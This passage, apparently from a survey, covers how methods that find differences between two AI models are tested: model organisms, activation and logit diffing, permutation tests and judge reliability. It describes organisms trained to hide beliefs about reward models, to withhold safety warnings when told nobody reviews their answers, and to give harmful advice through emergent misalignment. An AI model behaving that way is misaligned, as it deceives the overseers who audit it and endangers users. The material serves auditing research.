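| Qwen | language model | unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
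| Qwen | language model | much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen | language model | made-up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen | sparse autoencoder | counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often presented as simple and certain | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma | language model | shorter, less detailed answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma | language model | repetition | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma | language model | made-up facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
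| Gemma | sparse autoencoder | repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% |

The Qwen organism is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. Such training tends to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice, although the sparse-autoencoder method sometimes combined it with trivial differences, such as more frequent use of "as" and "or". The perfect accuracy in the first row is based on only about 17 of the 500 prompts, presumably because few WildChat users ask for advice that could do much harm.

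The most common difference, shorter answers, was unintended. The model organism's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model, and only the language-model method reported this. A tester who treated "gives risky financial advice" as the only correct answer would have had to mark that report as wrong, even though the change in length affected far more prompts than the harmful advice did.

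The Gemma organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B, silently assumes that its user is a woman, and neither method detected this. Kempf and colleagues found that the organism does show the trained behaviour on questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but WildChat contains few such questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated all 1,000 prompts and judged only 57 likely to reveal an assumption about the user's gender.

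The researchers then collected 200 answers to each of the 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female reader, and the original model did so slightly more often than the organism. The researchers also found no significant difference in a larger check on the 513 most suitable prompts from a sample of nearly 20,000. The judging was somewhat unreliable. Two pieces of packing advice for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one as assuming a female reader.

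There was hardly any gender difference to find on these prompts, so the methods were right not to report one. The same pair of models could still be a fair test if the prompts asked about wedding clothes.

### Reading the training topic from activations

A difference that rarely reaches the answers may still be visible inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it reads a text. Their Activation Difference Lens needs no prompts related to the training:

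1. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. At each of the five positions, the method subtracts the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averages the result over all the texts.
3. It turns each average difference into words by inserting it into a model as that model reads a neutral prompt, then checking which tokens the model rates as most likely to come next.
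4. It also adds a scaled version of the difference to the organism's activations while the organism answers 20 ordinary requests. This pushes the answers towards whatever the difference represents.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, step 3 gave words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text promoting high-growth stocks.

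The test set had 33 organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret, and the last was the model trained to express a love of cats.

To measure how useful the clues are, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of each organism's training. GPT-5 could also ask both models a limited number of questions. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each kind of organism. For false facts, naming the general topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific facts. The baseline agents saw the organism's ordinary answers to the 20 requests but no clues from the activations.

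| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens did much better, though for most organisms it identified the subject of the training but few of the details. The baselines did well on the guessing-game organisms, which openly describe the game to the user.

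Minder and colleagues interpret the result as a warning about model organisms. All the training texts for an organism share a topic, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that topic constantly, even when processing unrelated text. To test this explanation, they took the part of the organism's activations that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This made the organism's predictions worse on its training texts but, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary web text, which suggests that the constant signal is a form of overfitting. Broad training, like the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few or no such traces.

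If a single topic causes the traces, a more varied training set should weaken them. The researchers therefore mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 training documents for some of the false-fact organisms. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. However, the organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so the traces may have weakened partly because the inserted difference was smaller.

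### Reading it from token probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a signal that is less affected by this mixing. Their method needs only the logit, or score, that each model gives to every possible next token, and not the activations. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position it picks the 100 tokens whose logits increase most in the organism, then counts how often it picked each token. The tokens picked most often should indicate the subject of the training.

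In a model trained on false facts about cakes, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the original model at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, was higher at about two thirds of the positions, by 0.67 on average.

A rise of 2.94 in a token's logit makes it about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stays the same. Suppose "cake" has a one-in-a-million chance of being the next word in a text about tax law. At 19 times that chance, it would still appear only about once in 53,000 attempts. Comparing probabilities can therefore reveal a difference that a sample of answers would almost never show.

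Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on cake-baking organisms based on Qwen3 1.7B, using the same kind of agent and grading. They varied the training mix from no web text to twice as much web text as training documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and the agent got better grades with it. The comparison covered only one base model and one topic. It also used a version of the lens that turns differences into words with the logit lens, a simpler technique that Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the one in step 3. Diff Mining's lead over the stronger version may be smaller.

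A harder case was a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its builders had also trained it to hide these beliefs. On web text, Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52. For example, "chocolate" matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. On multilingual text, colour words came near the top, which matches the belief that Spanish answers score better if they mention a colour.

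These matches are easier to make if you already have the list of beliefs. "Perl" counts as a hit for the belief that Perl scripts score higher when they use full syntax, but nobody could infer that belief from the word alone. The tokens are good clues about where to look, but an auditor would still have to question the model to find out what it believes.

Diff Mining also finds changes that nobody intended. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one of five groups of tokens consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals. In many models whose builders had mixed web text into the training data, pornographic words became more likely.

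### The same behaviour from different training

Because narrow training leaves such strong traces, a high score on model organisms may be weak evidence that a method works on other models. The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for instance, trains one sparse autoencoder on the activations of both models and reserves some features for what they don't share. It recovered the behaviour of all ten organisms in its test, compared with six for an earlier version of the technique. But all ten were narrowly trained, and several resembled those of Minder and colleagues.

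In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms to find out how much the training method matters. They used seven training methods to give two small models one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same habit showed it about equally often. A language model that read the organisms' answers to unrelated prompts hardly ever guessed the habit, except for a few submarine models that the researchers left out of the main comparison.

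They then tried four techniques for reading the activations. Success varied widely between organisms with the same habit, and no training method was consistently the easiest to detect. The most realistic training method worked the habit into data from the model's original training, and its organisms were often among the hardest to read. Organisms that learned a habit only from another organism's answers were also hard to read. With one of the four techniques, an investigator identified the habit 16% of the time in these organisms, compared with 41% in those trained directly.

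These results also cast doubt on mixing in unrelated data as a general remedy. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of both kinds of data, mixing substantially lowered the same technique's success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. One reason these results differ from those of Minder and colleagues may be that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the habit constant.

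How a model is trained also affects the results of methods that only talk to it. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent question one organism at a time. With its best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on organisms trained on documents, but the tool brought only modest gains on those trained on conversations. A tester who trained every organism the same way could easily misjudge which method is best.

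### Checking what the training did

The known answer should describe how training actually changed the model, which may differ from what its builders intended. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed what 11 earlier projects had measured. All 11 reported how often the target behaviour appeared, but only four reported how well the models could still hold an ordinary conversation, and none did so fully. Measuring only the target behaviour can hide large differences. In one comparison, two models both showed the target behaviour about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself when asked an ordinary question.

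Attempts to reduce the damage from training can introduce new differences. Wang and colleagues trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. When they added general chat data to the training, 11% of the models' written reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model, because the chat data contained so many lists.

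Averaging the organism's weights with the original model's worked better. For an organism biased towards aggressive treatment of young patients, an average that was 80% organism showed the bias about as often as the organism itself, and its other abilities were closer to the original's. At 60% or less, the bias was too weak to meet the researchers' standard.

Some side effects usually remain, and a control can help separate them from the inserted difference. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five organisms and fine-tuned a control for each. One organism fails to warn users of obvious dangers if the system prompt indicates that nobody will review its answers, while its control always warns them. If fine-tuning shortens both models' answers, comparing the organism with its control instead of the original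 model excludes that side effect.

The trained behaviour in these organisms also stayed well hidden. The researchers tried ten techniques for drawing it out, collecting 100 answers per technique from every model, and the organisms showed it no more often than the controls. But when the researchers fine-tuned a random 5% of the weights on examples that openly showed the behaviour, the organisms picked it up faster than the controls.

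A method that compared answers to ordinary prompts would correctly find no sign of the hidden behaviour in such a pair. Unless the prompts include the trigger, the pair can test methods that have access to the weights but not methods that see only outputs. As with instructions, testers need to measure the behaviour on the prompts they plan to use. Before using AuditBench, Kane and colleagues filtered its Qwen3 14B organisms by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the untrained model. This left seven models, although the benchmark covers 14 behaviours.

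Fine-tuned pairs would also be useful for image generators. Dunlap and colleagues tested on ID² and then moved directly to two released models, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning. An intermediate test could use a copy of SDXL-Lightning fine-tuned on pictures of angry people surrounded by flames. Unlike the stored images in ID², this copy could respond to new prompts, so the tester could see whether CompCon's repeated search narrows to the prompts affected by the training. The tester would first have to check whether the copy also added flames to calm scenes and whether the training had changed the colours or style of other pictures.

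## Tests in which nothing, or nothing relevant, differs

Nearly every pair described so far contains a difference, so a method that always reports something can score well. The same method might report dozens of nonexistent differences between two real generators. To measure false alarms, testers need pairs that don't differ, or don't differ in any relevant way.

### Three kinds of control

| Control | What the testers do | What it can expose | Published tests with this control |
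|---|---|---|---|
| No-difference pair | run one generator twice on the same prompts, with new random seeds | differences due to chance alone | PromptSplit's Gaussian mixtures with all eight components alike; KEN on two identical distributions |
| Unchanged group | leave some prompts alone in a pair that differs on others | chance differences that outrank the real one; real differences attributed to too many prompts | PromptSplit's mountain images and green-product arguments; ID²'s distractors |
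| Irrelevant difference | add a second, obvious difference that the user didn't ask about | true reports that don't answer the question | SynD5 |

A no-difference pair is the most direct control, but the ones in the table use random points instead of a generator's outputs. For PromptSplit, Lotfian and colleagues gave each component exactly 100 points on each side, so no component could be more common on one side by chance. But a real generator produces several kinds of answer, and the number of each varies from run to run. VisDiffBench with half of its images swapped is more realistic, but its scoring doesn't distinguish a false alarm from no report.

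An unchanged group of prompts can show whether a method attributes a real difference to prompts that the difference doesn't affect. For example, a method might correctly find neon colours in peaceful scenes but then attribute them to all landscapes. A no-difference pair can't reveal this mistake, because it has no real difference that the method could attribute to the wrong prompts.

Unchanged groups are a weaker check on chance differences, at least when testers look only at the top of the list. In PromptSplit's style test, the painted cities and pop-art forests could each have an eigenvalue of up to about 0.33, so a chance difference among the mountain images was very unlikely to rank above them. Someone comparing two real generators doesn't know how many entries to trust, and the third may already be noise.

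A report of an irrelevant difference is a false alarm only in a loose sense, because the difference is real. More data therefore won't eliminate such reports. Only a stated goal, like those in SynD5, can rule them out.

### How large a chance difference can be

An idealised calculation shows why the size of an eigenvalue is not enough to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose a generator responds to the prompt "a pet" with a cat half the time and a dog the other half, and the embedding represents cats and dogs as completely dissimilar. The prompt makes up one eighth of the data, as each component did in the Gaussian-mixture test, and each side of the comparison has 100 images for this prompt.

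If the same generator produces both sides, each side will have about 50 cats, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation of the gap between the two counts is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1, so a gap of 7 percentage points is nothing unusual. By the same algebra as before, the gap appears as a pair of eigenvalues, one positive and one negative, of typical size

1/8 × 0.071 ≈ 0.009

Now suppose that another prompt, also with a share of one eighth, reveals a real difference. One generator always draws a red car, and the other draws something completely unlike it in 5% of its images. This gives an eigenvalue of

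1/8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006

The chance difference among the pets will rank above the real difference about half of the time. With eight prompts like "a pet", the largest eigenvalue produced by chance would typically be about 0.015.

Larger samples help because chance gaps shrink with the square root of the sample size, while real differences stay the same. With 10,000 images per side, the typical eigenvalue for the pets would be about 0.0009.

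Lotfian and colleagues saw something similar when they compared SDXL with PixArt-Σ on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The main modes already appeared with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs per model, though some had minor flaws. Beyond 30,000 pairs, the top three to five modes hardly changed, but the smaller ones still fluctuated. Their comparisons of language models also include a mode with a low eigenvalue, on which the two models largely agree. These checks help identify stable modes, but they don't provide a cut-off below which a user should ignore an eigenvalue.

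### Permutation tests

A permutation test, of the kind Prompt Detective uses, can provide a cut-off by turning the data into many artificial no-difference pairs:

1. Compute a statistic on the real pair, such as the largest eigenvalue.
2. Pool the outputs from both sides and remove the labels that say which generator made them.
3. Shuffle the pool and split it into two sets of the original sizes.
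4. Compute the same statistic on these two sets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of all 1,000 results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses essentially this procedure to check which model an online service is running. Its statistic is the three-term distance behind the Kernel Inception Distance. The paper also describes an alternative, repeatedly drawing both sets from the same model to create pairs with no true difference. This requires access to the model, whereas a permutation test needs only the outputs already collected.

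*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) points out that a test with m shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1). With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

The test assumes that if the two generators behave identically, every way of dividing the outputs between the two sides is equally likely. When both generators received the same prompts, this holds only for divisions that keep the prompts balanced, so the shuffling should take place within each prompt. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) gives the example of two question-answering models, where each permutation swaps their outputs for the same input. In *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (2022), the hypothesis under test is that the results are independent of the labels of the systems that produced them.

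Shuffling all the outputs together would give one side both answers to some prompts and no answers to others. The shuffled sides would then differ in their prompts as well as their outputs, which would make their eigenvalues too large and hide some real differences.

When each prompt has several outputs, the way to shuffle them depends on how they were generated. ID² has three images per prompt on each side, so one could pool the six and randomly assign three to each side. But if each image on one side shares a random seed with an image on the other, the two images aren't independent, and the shuffle should only swap images with the same seed.

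Testing each prompt separately can reveal differences that a ranking by size would miss. In the red car example, suppose 5 of one generator's 100 images show something else and none of the other's do. If the generators didn't differ on this prompt, all five would come from the same generator about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence. With 10 such images out of 200, that probability is about 0.2%. At that sample size, the typical eigenvalue produced by chance for the pets is still about 0.006, as large as the real one, so a ranking by size would be about equally likely to put either first.

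A permutation test can only detect differences that its statistic reflects. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* makes this point about its own test, which compares outputs only by a measure of semantic similarity. If the embedding behind that measure ignores a difference, a large p-value is no evidence that the difference is absent.

Each shuffle must also repeat any search that the method carries out. CompCon, for instance, proposes many attributes and keeps the ones that best separate the two sides. Testing only those attributes on the same data would ignore that they were chosen because they separated it best. Dunlap and colleagues estimate that one attribute search costs about $0.50, so 99 repeats would cost roughly $50. PromptSplit took 207 seconds on 30,000 pairs per model with 3,000 random features, so 99 repeats would take nearly six hours.

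When a method produces a written description, it takes less work to fix the description first and then test it on new prompts. Kempf and colleagues do this with 500 held-out prompts. If the two models were the same, their judge should attribute a behaviour to the expected model about half the time.

These tests also show why accuracy and frequency should be reported separately. An earlier score combined the two by measuring how much more often a behaviour applies to one model than to the other. Suppose the judge sees one behaviour on 24 of the 500 prompts and attributes it to the correct model every time. It sees another on all 500, and is right on 262 and wrong on 238. Both behaviours score 24/500, or 4.8%. A judge that guessed would do at least as well on the second behaviour about 15% of the time, but on the first only about once in 17 million tries.

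### Testing many differences at once

A method may report dozens of differences, and about one in 20 false ones will pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. With 135 false hypotheses, about seven would pass.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with (i/M) × q, where q is the rate the tester is willing to accept. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that hypothesis and all those above it in the list. Here is an example with five hypotheses and q = 0.05:

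| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | no |

Without a correction, the first four would pass. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which applies the limit of 0.01 to all five, only the first would pass. If the fourth p-value had been 0.039, the first four would have passed under Benjamini-Hochberg, including the third, which is above its own limit.

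The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. On a no-difference pair, every accepted hypothesis is false, so a procedure with q = 0.05 should accept nothing in at least 95% of runs. Testers can check this by comparing one generator with itself many times.

Pope and colleagues apply the procedure at q = 0.05 to all the hypotheses from one set of prompts. Their p-values come from the Mann-Whitney test, which tests whether the judge's scores tend to be higher for one model's answers than for the other's. They calculate the p-values with a formula instead of by shuffling because they need very small ones. If only one hypothesis out of 135 is to be accepted, its p-value must be at most 0.00037, and getting a p-value that small by shuffling would take about 2,700 shuffles.

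### The model that had unlearned Harry Potter

The closest Pope and colleagues come to a no-difference pair is their comparison of Llama 2 7B with the version trained to forget Harry Potter. They raised the number of judged answers per hypothesis to 400, from 80 in the persona tests, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Prompts | Hypotheses | Validated |
|---|---|---|
| Persona statements | 135 | 0 |
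| BOLD (sentences to complete, many about people) | 50 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 15 | 0.67 |

The 135 persona hypotheses had an average AUC of 0.50, which is what guessing would give. Pope and colleagues conclude that their pipeline doesn't hallucinate differences. The result does show that the check can reject a long list of plausible descriptions written by a strong language model.

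However, the two models have different weights, and they also behaved differently on the BOLD prompts. The unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words or gave wrong facts. These differences were small, with an average AUC of 0.59. Nobody knows whether the models also differ slightly on the persona prompts, so the zero could mean that there was no difference or that the test missed one.

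According to Pope and colleagues' planning formula, a test with 400 judgments and 135 hypotheses has roughly an 80% chance of validating a lone hypothesis with an AUC of 0.62, but only about a 5% chance if the AUC is 0.55. If all 135 hypotheses had an AUC of 0.55, about seven should still have passed. None did, which is good evidence against a widespread difference of that size but not against a few isolated ones.

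The result also depends on the judge model. When Pope and colleagues repeated the comparison with other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite validated about one hypothesis across all three sets of prompts and GPT-5 nano about two, compared with ten for Qwen. A less sensitive judge can therefore make a method look free of false alarms.

A rejected hypothesis isn't always a false alarm. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 sometimes described a difference so ambiguously that the judge separated the two models in the wrong direction. The test is one-sided, so it rejects such hypotheses even when the difference is real.

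The paper's appendix contains further runs with different judges and settings, but none compares a model with itself. Such a run would only require sampling Llama 2 7B twice with new seeds and putting both sets of answers through the whole pipeline. At nine cents per hypothesis, the cost in the unlearning comparison, testing all 200 hypotheses would cost about $19. Repeating the run 20 times would cost less than $400 and show whether false alarms are as rare as the theory predicts.

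### Attributes and differences that do not exist

Another way to look for false alarms is to check whether a method accepts a wrong answer. Dunlap and colleagues did this with part of CompCon by computing divergence scores for five random visual attributes on ten ID² items. The divergence score is the share of prompts on which CLIP detects the attribute in A's images but not in B's. The highest score for a random attribute was 1%, compared with 15% for real attributes.

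Only 50 of the 250 prompts are affected, so the highest possible score is about 20%, which makes the 15% better than it looks. A score of 1% corresponds to two or three prompts.

This test covers CLIP's counting but not the search that comes before it. The best of GPT-4o's many plausible phrases is likely to score higher by chance than the best of five random ones.

Attributes that appear in only some images are also more likely to produce false differences than attributes that never appear. Suppose one generator makes both sets of images and adds a tree to half of them at random, and CLIP detects every tree. In a quarter of image pairs, only A's image will have a tree. CompCon classifies a prompt as diverging if most of its three image pairs diverge, which would happen on about 16% of prompts. That is as high as the score for real attributes, even though both sets come from the same generator.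 Few attributes vary this much on every prompt, but one that did so on a fifth of them would still score about 3%.

The score counts prompts where only A has a tree but doesn't subtract those where only B has one. Calculating the score in both directions and taking the difference would largely fix this. Testers could also get a no-difference pair from ID² as it is, by running CompCon on an item's 200 distractors alone. Any attribute CompCon reported would be a false alarm, and the highest score would indicate how far above zero a real attribute's score has to be.

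*DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises invented differences in a simpler task, describing how two single images differ. The benchmark has 1,075 image pairs with an average of 6.25 differences each. Experts corrected lists of differences generated by several models and added missing ones. An LLM judge checks which listed differences a description covers, and then whether its other claims are true.

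The hallucination rate is the number of invented differences divided by the number of listed ones. For example, suppose a pair has six listed differences, and a model describes four correctly, gets one wrong and invents two. Its hallucination rate is 2/6, or 33%. The inventions also lower its precision, which is 4/7, or 57%. The judge doesn't penalise correct extra details, or differences that the experts couldn't settle. Larger models covered more of the listed differences, but they invented fewer only in some model families.

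These false alarms are errors of perception, such as reporting a hat that isn't there. A difference between two single images is real even if it would disappear with a new random seed, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method mistakes chance variation for a difference between generators. Every pair in it also contains a difference, because Wei and colleagues filtered out identical images. The hallucination rate would be undefined for identical pairs anyway, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

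## Scoring an answer against the known difference

Testers decide whether a method found the known difference by comparing its report with that difference. They do this in several ways, and the same report can pass under one rule and fail under another.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 prompts mention strong emotion, and A adds flames on 30 of those 50. Suppose a method reports one difference, "A's images have a red colour palette, on prompts about dramatic scenes", and flags 80 prompts. Of those 80, 40 mention strong emotion, and A added flames on 24.

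| Rule | How the invented report does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the differences | one inserted, one reported | pass |
| Check the flagged prompts | 40 of the 80 flagged prompts are affected, out of 50 affected prompts in all | precision 50%, recall 80% |
| Require the same meaning | a red palette is not flames | 0 |
| Allow half marks | a red palette is related to flames | 0.5 |
| Predict which generator made a new image | flames make 30% of A's images redder on such prompts | AUC 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5) |

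Counting the reported differences requires no judgment, but it doesn't test whether the method described the difference correctly. A method that reported one difference and got it completely wrong would also pass.

### Checking the flagged prompts

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are really affected, and recall is the share of affected prompts that the method flagged:

precision = (flagged and affected) / flagged

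recall = (flagged and affected) / affected

Recall and precision are each easy to maximise alone. Flagging all 1,000 prompts gives 100% recall but 5% precision, while flagging a single enraged-soprano prompt gives 100% precision but 2% recall. The invented report's 50% precision is well above chance, since 80 prompts picked at random would have a precision of about 5%.

Testers have to decide which prompts count as affected. If they count only the 30 prompts that led to flames, the report's recall is still 80% (24 of 30), but its precision drops from 50% to 30% (24 of 80).

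Dunlap and colleagues compare CompCon's description of the affected prompts with the known description. They don't report precision or recall for the prompts themselves, although ID² records which 50 of each item's 250 prompts are affected. An easy way to calculate both would be to have a language model pick out the prompts that fit CompCon's description. This would show how well a vague answer such as "cozy environments" identifies the affected prompts.

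CompCon's own search favours something close to precision, since a description doesn't score higher for covering more of the affected prompts. "Opera singers in a rage" would score higher than "strong emotion" if flames appeared more reliably behind opera singers.

A high share can also come from something the description omits. When CompCon compared PixArt with SDXL-Lightning, it linked a menacing appearance to prompts that give feelings to inanimate objects. Most of the prompts GPT-4o wrote to fit this description were also alliterative, such as "horrified hamburger" and "terrified teapot". The description doesn't mention alliteration, so someone who wrote new prompts from it might get a different result.

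### Judging modes by eye

Lotfian and colleagues judge PromptSplit's controlled tests by counting the large eigenvalues and looking at the pairs most closely aligned with each mode. They report no precision or recall and run no rival method on the same pairs. Their runtime comparison covers only PromptSplit's exact and approximate versions.

Readers can calculate precision and recall for the test with coloured digits, because the paper names the top ten modes ("three gray", "six color" and so on). These are exactly the ten mismatched prompts, so both scores are 100%. But this depends on stopping at ten, which the testers knew was the right number. Their chart shows 16 eigenvalues. If a user had accepted all 16 and the other six pointed to unaffected prompts, precision would have been 63%.

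Looking at the top samples is weaker evidence than it seems. They are chosen because they fit the mode best, so they will usually look cleaner than the rest of it. The person looking also knows what to expect. Someone who has just inserted oil-painted cities will recognise them at the top of a mode, and may never find out that photographs of mountains start to appear 300 places further down. Inspection also doesn't produce a number, so it can't show that one method is slightly better than another.

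The style test already has the labels needed for a better check, which show that 1,000 of the test side's images are oil-painted cities. A tester could rank all the test-side images by how closely they align with the first mode, take the top 1,000 and count the oil-painted cities among them. If there were 950, precision and recall would both be 95%.

### A language model as the marker

When a method returns a sentence, someone has to judge whether it means the same as the known answer. In ID², GPT-4o does this by rating the similarity of two phrases from 1 to 3, which Dunlap and colleagues convert to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The judge's instructions give examples for the attribute "nature":

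- "dark clouds" gets 0;
- "waterfalls" gets 0.5;
- "beautiful landscapes" gets 1.

A red palette gets half a mark for flames on the same principle.

An answer that is related to the known difference but doesn't name it gets half marks, so vague answers can score fairly well. A method that gave only such answers would average 0.50, which is higher than VisDiff's top-1 score of 0.47 on ID². Reporting full and half marks separately would show how often a method named the difference itself.

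To check the judge, three people marked 25 predictions using the same rubric. Agreement between the people and the judge was 0.635, and agreement among the people was 0.667. Both figures are weighted Cohen's kappas, which compare the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. "Weighted" means that confusing a score of 0 with a score of 1 counts as a larger disagreement than confusing a score of 0 with a score of 0.5.

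For example, suppose that two markers each give ten 0s, five 0.5s and ten 1s. If they handed these out at random, their marks would differ by a total of about 12 points over the 25 predictions. If they actually differ by half a point on eight predictions, the total is 4, and kappa is 1 − 4/12 = 0.667. So a kappa of this size is compatible with different marks on about a third of the predictions. A ninth disagreement would lower it to about 0.62, which means that the gap between 0.667 and 0.635 is worth less than one half mark. (This assumes that the penalty is proportional to the difference in marks. Dunlap and colleagues don't say which weights they used.)

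On this evidence the judge is about as reliable as a person, but 25 predictions is a very small sample. The standard error in the example is about 0.1, so the check could miss that the judge is noticeably worse than a person. An overall kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one method. A consistent preference for one method's answers would not cancel out over 60 items, as random errors mostly do.

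Pope and colleagues checked their judge on 60 hypotheses, half of which it had accepted as naming the inserted persona. Two of the researchers marked the same 60. One agreed with the judge on 83% of them (unweighted kappa 0.67), the other agreed with it on 77% (0.53), and the two researchers agreed with each other on 77% (0.55).

Even the better of these figures means ten disagreements, enough to allow a large error in the headline result that 65% of contexts revealed the persona. The correct figure would be about 43% if the judge had wrongly accepted all ten hypotheses, and about 77% if it had wrongly rejected them all. Neither extreme is likely. The kappa between the two researchers implies that one accepted more than half of the hypotheses and the other fewer than half, so the judge was stricter than one and more lenient than the other.

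The result also depends on how testers combine the verdicts. Pope and colleagues' rule that one match in 35 contexts is enough would be lenient even if the judge made no mistakes. If each context has a chance r of giving a match, and the contexts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − r)³⁵

For opposition to LGBTQ rights, the hardest persona, r was only 0.10, but the formula still gives 97%. The rule therefore treats this persona the same as the wish to influence the world, which 88% of contexts revealed. A user would see a large difference, because only three or four of the 35 hypotheses would name the harder persona and nothing would indicate which ones to believe. The paper's appendix also mentions a stricter threshold of 18 matches, which 28 of the 36 personas reach based on the average rates.

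### When one model writes, answers and marks

GPT-4o's several roles in ID² could inflate CompCon's scores in two ways. As a judge, it may give higher scores to its own phrasing, and it may also be unusually good at describing prompts it wrote. If GPT-4o writes about a lake at dawn when asked for something serene, it will probably answer "serene" when later shown the lake, whereas another model might answer "landscapes". GPT-4o has no such advantage in describing the difference between two real generators, because nobody wrote the prompts to fit a hidden description.

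Even a modest scoring bias would affect the comparison between methods. CompCon leads VisDiff by 0.13 on the top-ranked attribute, and giving CompCon an undeserved half mark on a quarter of the items would account for nearly all of that lead.

For attributes, however, Dunlap and colleagues' other results suggest that the bias is small. When IDEFICS proposed the attributes instead of GPT-4o, CompCon still scored 0.56, well above VisDiff. The LLM-only approach relied entirely on GPT-4o and scored 0.08, so familiar phrasing alone doesn't raise the score much. A bias is harder to rule out for the prompt descriptions. When Llama 3 wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.46. Llama 3 may have written worse descriptions, or GPT-4o may have been less likely to accept descriptions it hadn't written.

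A second judge from another developer could help to settle this. The test would be easy to run because it needs only the saved answers and the known ones. A stricter judge would lower every score, so the gap between versions of CompCon matters more than the scores themselves. If the gap between the GPT-4o and Llama 3 descriptions shrank a lot under the new judge, that would suggest the old one was biased. Dunlap and colleagues don't report such a test. They could also compare scores on items whose known answers came from GPT-4o with scores on those whose answers came from Claude or the researchers.

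Kempf and colleagues have a similar problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash both writes and judges their hypotheses. They also used a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for the hidden assumption that the user is a woman, but on English prompts the two judges disagreed about whether the original or the fine-tuned model made this assumption more often.

Pope and colleagues used models from three developers to write the hypotheses, test them and match them to the persona. They also changed which model tested the hypotheses and repeated their comparisons of real models. This change seems to affect absolute scores more than rankings. For the Llama 3 model with ten edited facts, Qwen validated an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 14 and GPT-5 nano 17. But all three found the most differences after training on another model's reasoning, fewer after the factual edits and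 the fewest after the unlearning of Harry Potter.

### Predicting which generator produced an output

Testers can also check whether a description helps a judge tell the two generators' new outputs apart, without using the known difference. Pope and colleagues measure this by AUC (area under the curve), the share of output pairs, one from each model, in which the judge scores the original model's output higher. Ties count as half.

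Suppose three answers from the original model score 90, 70 and 40, and three from the altered model score 60, 30 and 20. Pairing each original answer with each altered one gives nine pairs. The original model's answer scores higher in eight of them, all except 40 against 60, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

A description can do well on this test without being the right answer:

| Hypotheses | AUC in the same context | AUC in other contexts |
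|---|---|---|
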